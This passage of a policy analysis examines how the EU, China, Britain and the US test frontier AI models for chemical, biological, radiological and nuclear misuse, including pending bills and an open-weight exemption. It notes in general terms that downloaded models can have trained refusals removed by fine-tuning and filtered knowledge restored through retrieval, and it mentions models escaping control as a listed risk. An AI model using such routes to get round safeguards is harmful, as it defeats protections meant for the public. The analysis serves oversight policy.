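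This applies mainly to weapon design. The 2025 workshop experts thought stealing material and sabotaging facilities mattered more for terrorism, and testers need less secret information to study those threats. The Commission already has inspectors who track civil nuclear material across the EU, and its Joint Research Centre works on nuclear forensics and detection. Both could help the AI Office write a decent test on smuggling or dirty bombs. The Amazon study, which took that approach, found uplift only for radiological weapons, so those would be a good place for the AI Office to start.

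### China

Chinese officials recognized the problem early, at least on paper. On 9 September 2024, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which stated that developers must not train models on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

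Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed it with several AI institutions, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025). The framework warns that knowledge about missiles and about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could slip out of control. This list includes missiles but not radiological weapons, which are part of the usual Western abbreviation, CBRN. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the warning perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training. China Daily, a state newspaper, similarly explains that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the foundations of these subjects.

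The main countermeasure is still to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This suits China because many of its leading models have open weights. Users who download such a model can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters, but any information missing from its training has to come from another source.

A model can still use dangerous information that was filtered out of its training data. Carnegie notes that version 2.0 also raises concerns about "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents while it answers. An extremist group could give a model the papers that its developer had removed, and a capable model would understand them. Filtering also has to leave in ordinary physics and microbiology, and a strong model might work out some of the removed material from that. Filtering still makes misuse harder, probably more so for a novice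 than for a trained team.

Neither TC260 nor CNCERT/CC is a weapons laboratory, and the framework is guidance with no penalties of its own. However, Chinese law requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering some public chatbots. Officials could test for weapons knowledge at that stage, though the process is better known for checking political content. China's nuclear weapon scientists could do the same work as NNSA's, and if they are, the government has strong reasons not to disclose it.

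Most public evidence of actual testing comes from elsewhere. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk analysis in July 2025 that included biology and chemistry. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested fell in its middle, "yellow" zone, where developers should strengthen safeguards. Americans have tested Chinese models too. CAISI has assessed several, and Reflection used Kimi K3 in a small trial with novices. Foreign testers can do this without China's permission because the weights are public, but they cannot make a Chinese developer respond to what they find.

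### Voluntary testing beside legal duties

Britain and the EU are the clearest examples of the two approaches. The table covers the public record up to early December 2026.

| Part of the work | Voluntary testing by an institute (UK) | Carried out? | Legal duties on developers (EU) | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The developer agrees, or AISI downloads open weights | Yes, since 2023 | The AI Office can demand access, including weights | In force since August 2026; no announced use |
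| Biological and chemical tests | AISI runs them, with help from defence scientists | Yes, with some results published | Developers must assess these risks before release; the AI Office may test too | Developers do test; contractors for the AI Office began in 2026, with no known results |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Not among the examples in AISI's mandate; design questions would need cleared weapon scientists | Unclear | Developers must assess both risks | In part; without a government's help, only on unclassified knowledge |
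| Reporting | AISI informs the government and developers, and publishes a selection | Yes, in part | Developers report to the AI Office | Yes, though OpenAI missed at least one incident report |
| Getting weaknesses fixed | AISI can only advise | Safeguards have improved; AISI's share in this is hard to isolate | The AI Office can require safeguards, impose fines or withdraw a model | Dialogues since 2025 and formal questions since August 2026; no known CBRN order |

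## Outside reviews and proposals to change who is responsible

Testing in the United States, as in Britain, depends on companies' cooperation, and since June 2026 no public order has required DOE or CAISI to test models for CBRN risks. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would bind the companies, the agencies or both. None appeared to have passed by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

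### A compulsory programme at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill that would give DOE the most on 29 September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938, testing would work like this:

1. DOE sets up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
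2. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must take part.
3. These developers give DOE whatever it needs on request, which may include code, training data and model weights.
4. DOE offers standardized and classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and gives each developer a formal report on the risks it found.
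5. A developer that refuses to take part, or withholds information, may not release the model, whether as a paid service or as open weights.
6. Violators pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.
7. DOE sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates it every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but doesn't require their models to pass. A company could still release a model after DOE reported that it gave excellent advice on building a dirty bomb. The bill also sets no time limit for the tests, so it is unclear whether a company that has handed over its model must wait for the result before releasing it.

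The minimum fine adds up to $365 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay about 1.8% of it, less than the EU's maximum of 3%, but the fine would ruin a small developer.

The bill does not mention nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. It would require DOE to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a risk of "weaponization" by hostile states, terrorist groups abroad or other enemies of the United States. DOE would surely read this as covering CBRN weapons, but the wording fits a lone American attacker less well. The same list includes models escaping control, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and labour markets, so DOE would have to balance CBRN tests against a lot of other work.

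The best argument for the bill is that DOE already has the weapon scientists and the classified computers. DOE could demand a model's weights and do its own fine-tuning instead of relying on whatever copy the company chose to provide. Hawley told Axios, in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, that the law would guarantee "common-sense testing and oversight" and leave Congress better informed.

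The main objection to the bill is that it provides no funding, while the DOE budget that supports nuclear testing of AI models has barely grown. Without enough testers, a compulsory programme could develop a backlog or become a formality in which companies send files that nobody has time to examine. The White House objects to AI regulation more generally, warning that it could slow innovation and help China.

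The Senate sent the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 to its commerce committee on the day the bill was introduced. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as proposed in early 2026, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

### Proposals centred on the Commerce Department

House members have mostly favoured Commerce instead. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

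Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which he called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Either amount would only be an authorization, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

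CAISI has agreements with the leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so putting the work there would require the least change. But a permanent CAISI would still need DOE to judge models' answers about warheads, and the bill does not seem to require companies to submit their models.

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan went further on 23 July, when they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also had a section on CAISI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden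 state AI laws for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but private organizations would do much of the checking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. All developers of models above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion would have to hire an "independent verification organization" with a licence from the Under Secretary. (The two upper groups also have minimum revenues.)

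If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. S. 2938 gives DOE no comparable power to stop a dangerous model whose developer has cooperated.

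The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers a model that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by providing help with such a weapon. The help must be "not publicly available", which excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form".

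That exclusion could leave out much of the risk that researchers have tried to measure, because a model may help people mainly by finding, explaining and combining material that is already public. A company could argue that a model that taught published methods to a novice posed no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A regulator could reply that advice tailored to one person's failed experiment is not available anywhere else in a similar form, and courts would have to settle the dispute.

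Private verifiers would bring in experts from outside government. The developers would presumably pay for them, which could create a conflict of interest. To guard against this, the sponsors would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report on their independence every year.

The objection is more serious for nuclear risk. A private verifier could hire virologists, but it couldn't hire someone to mark answers about warhead design without the government's clearance and cooperation. The sponsors' summary allows verifiers to subcontract specialized work but includes no role for DOE or NNSA.

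Neither bill would do much about specialized biology models. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for them, while both bills use a single threshold of 10^26. DOE could lower its threshold only if Congress approved the change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, and models built for a narrow range of tasks fall outside the Act's definition.

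In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending before the House energy and commerce committee that month. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

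The July 2026 House bill for a nuclear evaluation programme at NNSA is the bill closest to what Trump withdrew, and it is narrower than any of these proposals. It would again publicly assign this work to the agency best able to do it, but would not change who is responsible for biology.

### The defence bills and the new Congress

Congress passes a defence authorization act nearly every year, so members often attach other proposals to it. The July bill on NNSA is evidence, though not proof, that the act for 2026 had not already created such a programme.

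The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text printed on 8 December 2026, lists many research and testing provisions, including pilot programmes on cloud laboratories and on data security for AI systems. None of the headings in that list concerns testing frontier models for CBRN misuse. But an instruction to NNSA on such testing would more naturally go in the separate division on DOE's national security work, so the bill could still contain one.

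In October, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill might produce useful information about the commercial models the Pentagon already uses, but it is not a plan for finding out what a terrorist could learn from a chatbot.

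Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The change may matter more for oversight than for these bills. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act already have sponsors from both parties, and they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But the new committee chairs can hold hearings without his agreement, and could ask NNSA in a closed session whether it ever wrote the yearly assessment that Biden ordered.

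### Reviews of the 2026 order

Outside reviewers have scrutinized Trump's June 2026 order more than the CBRN assignments it left out. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a target.

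In October the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objected to the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. (Under the order, two other departments share the work of building the benchmark, but the final decision belongs to the NSA's director.)

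Both reviews are about a process for measuring hacking ability, so their points don't automatically apply to CBRN risks. The table shows whether each point does.

| Point about the cyber process | Does it carry over to CBRN? |
|---|---|
| Developers may decline (Congressional Research Service) | Yes. Makers of specialized biology models have even less reason to join a cyber review |
| The criteria may be too narrow (Congressional Research Service) | Yes, and more strongly, because the order's criteria leave CBRN out |
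| The review may be too short (Congressional Research Service) | Yes. Thirty days is enough for questions and red-teaming but not for a laboratory trial |
| Stored model details attract attackers (Congressional Research Service) | Yes. A stolen model without refusals could help with any kind of weapon |
| One agency sets and applies the standard (Federation of American Scientists) | Yes, but the proposed remedy fits biology better than nuclear weapons |
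| The "trusted partners" who get early access have no published criteria (Federation of American Scientists) | Barely. They get access mainly to repair software, and CBRN defence has no close equivalent |

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These outside organizations work for government agencies under long-term agreements that limit their other work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

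NNSA has the same double role in nuclear testing, perhaps even more so. When it worked with Anthropic on the classifier, it wrote the list of warning signs and then checked the results. But the centres the Federation names were chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity, and very few people outside the weapons laboratories could correct NNSA on warhead design.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are themselves federally funded research centres, so one could mark tests the other wrote. They would be independent of the developers but not of NNSA, which funds them. The proposal is much easier to copy in biology, where many qualified people work outside government and most of the material is unclassified.

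In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, generally welcome the order. One of them, Theo Bearman, wants officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover, so that the government doesn't discover those risks only after they materialize. O'Brien adds that officials should look at models that companies use only internally, since the most capable ones often start there.

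Widening the criteria would be the simplest proposed change, because the president could make it without Congress. The argument against it is that the NSA knows about hacking but not about biological viruses, so it would have to share the decision with DOE and health officials. Officials would also have to answer at least five questions instead of the one clear question they have now.

Bearman also wants the final framework to specify how companies must act on findings before releasing a model. That would address a weakness of S. 2938, which lets a developer ignore a bad result.

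### The exemption for open-weight models

The voluntary framework that followed the order in August is unpublished. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO it leaves out open-weight models. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covers open models from American companies. The exemption matters more for CBRN risks than it might seem because of where safeguards run.

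When someone uses a closed model, a classifier on the company's servers can check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The company can then block the exchange or close the account. Requests to a downloaded model never reach those servers. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to run. The only safeguards in the weights themselves are the refusals trained into the model, and users can remove those by fine-tuning.

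There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Open models did not match the best closed ones in August, so few would have qualified for review anyway under a test of the most advanced hacking ability. American developers also compete with free Chinese models, and delaying American releases might send users to those models, over which Washington has even less influence. CAISI can examine any open model after release without asking permission. The exemption also may not be permanent. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities jumped.

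These arguments work better for hacking than for CBRN weapons. Concentrating on the best models makes some sense in cybersecurity, because defenders can use early access to repair software before attackers get the same tools. Human vulnerability to a biological weapon can't be fixed in 30 days. A model that can give enough help with such a weapon is dangerous even if better models exist. An open model could reach the level at which companies put special safeguards on their closed models, and still escape review because more capable models had since been released.

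Testing before release is also most valuable for an open model, because it is the developer's last chance to remove dangerous material or decide not to publish. Of the two main bills, S. 2938 treats publishing the weights as a release, and would also cover a company that substantially modified a downloaded model above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Neither bill could do much about a model that a foreign developer had already put online.

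### One lead agency or several

Hawley and Blumenthal want a single programme at DOE. Trump's AI Action Plan recommends that CAISI lead with help from other agencies. The FRONTIER Act would have an Under Secretary oversee a market of private verifiers.

The record offers some support for putting one agency in charge. Memorandum 25 named a lead for nuclear tests, and NNSA very likely tested at least one model. The memorandum named no lead for classified biological tests, and there is no public evidence that those took place. This is only one comparison, and NNSA had a head start because it had begun red-teaming Claude before Biden signed the memorandum.

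One agency can be in charge without running every test. DOE has to do the work that involves nuclear secrets, and CAISI has closer relations with the AI companies. A good arrangement would probably keep both involved and make one of them answerable to Congress for anything they miss.

Experts at a February 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists said that officials often don't understand what current models can do, and that developers often don't understand nuclear operations. The discussion was mainly about AI in nuclear command, but the regular communication channels the Federation suggested between agencies, developers and the national laboratories would suit misuse testing just as well.

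### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The White House prefers voluntary testing, but the sponsors of both main bills want legal duties. Five leading developers already have voluntary agreements with CAISI, and some provide models with safeguards removed. A company under a legal duty might stop volunteering anything beyond what the law required.

However, a voluntary system misses the company with the most to hide, and the government can also disrupt it. In early 2026 the president, not Anthropic, interrupted the company's cooperation with the government. A law that bound only developers would not have prevented that interruption. S. 2938 would also require DOE to run the programme, which would have made it harder for a president to exclude one company from testing over an unrelated dispute.

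NNSA's documented shortages are of computers and specialist staff, not of companies willing to be tested, so making testing mandatory may not be the most urgent need for nuclear risk. More funding would help whether testing is voluntary or mandatory, and a legal duty without it would mostly lead to late reports.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that the proposal's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". This is a serious problem for CBRN testing. For example, there is not yet an agreed test of whether a model gives too much help with a radiological weapon. A law could require companies to hand over their model weights without such a test, which favours starting with access and reporting requirements and adding a pass mark later.

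### Secret or published results

Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration has kept its framework secret and that some lawmakers have attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". The Federation of American Scientists wants published criteria for trusted partners. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish redacted audits, while S. 2938 would send results to developers and Congress without requiring anyone to publish them.

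Secrecy is easier to justify for these tests than for most government work. If governments publish the questions, developers can train their models to answer them. Would-be attackers could also use published results to choose a model. This risk is most serious for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. However, Britain's AI Security Institute publishes trends and selected results in biology and chemistry without revealing its tests, so some openness is possible.

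Officials who test AI models for nuclear risks could publish how many models they have examined and when, and let people with security clearances check the rest. GAO could do that checking without a new law if a congressional committee asked.
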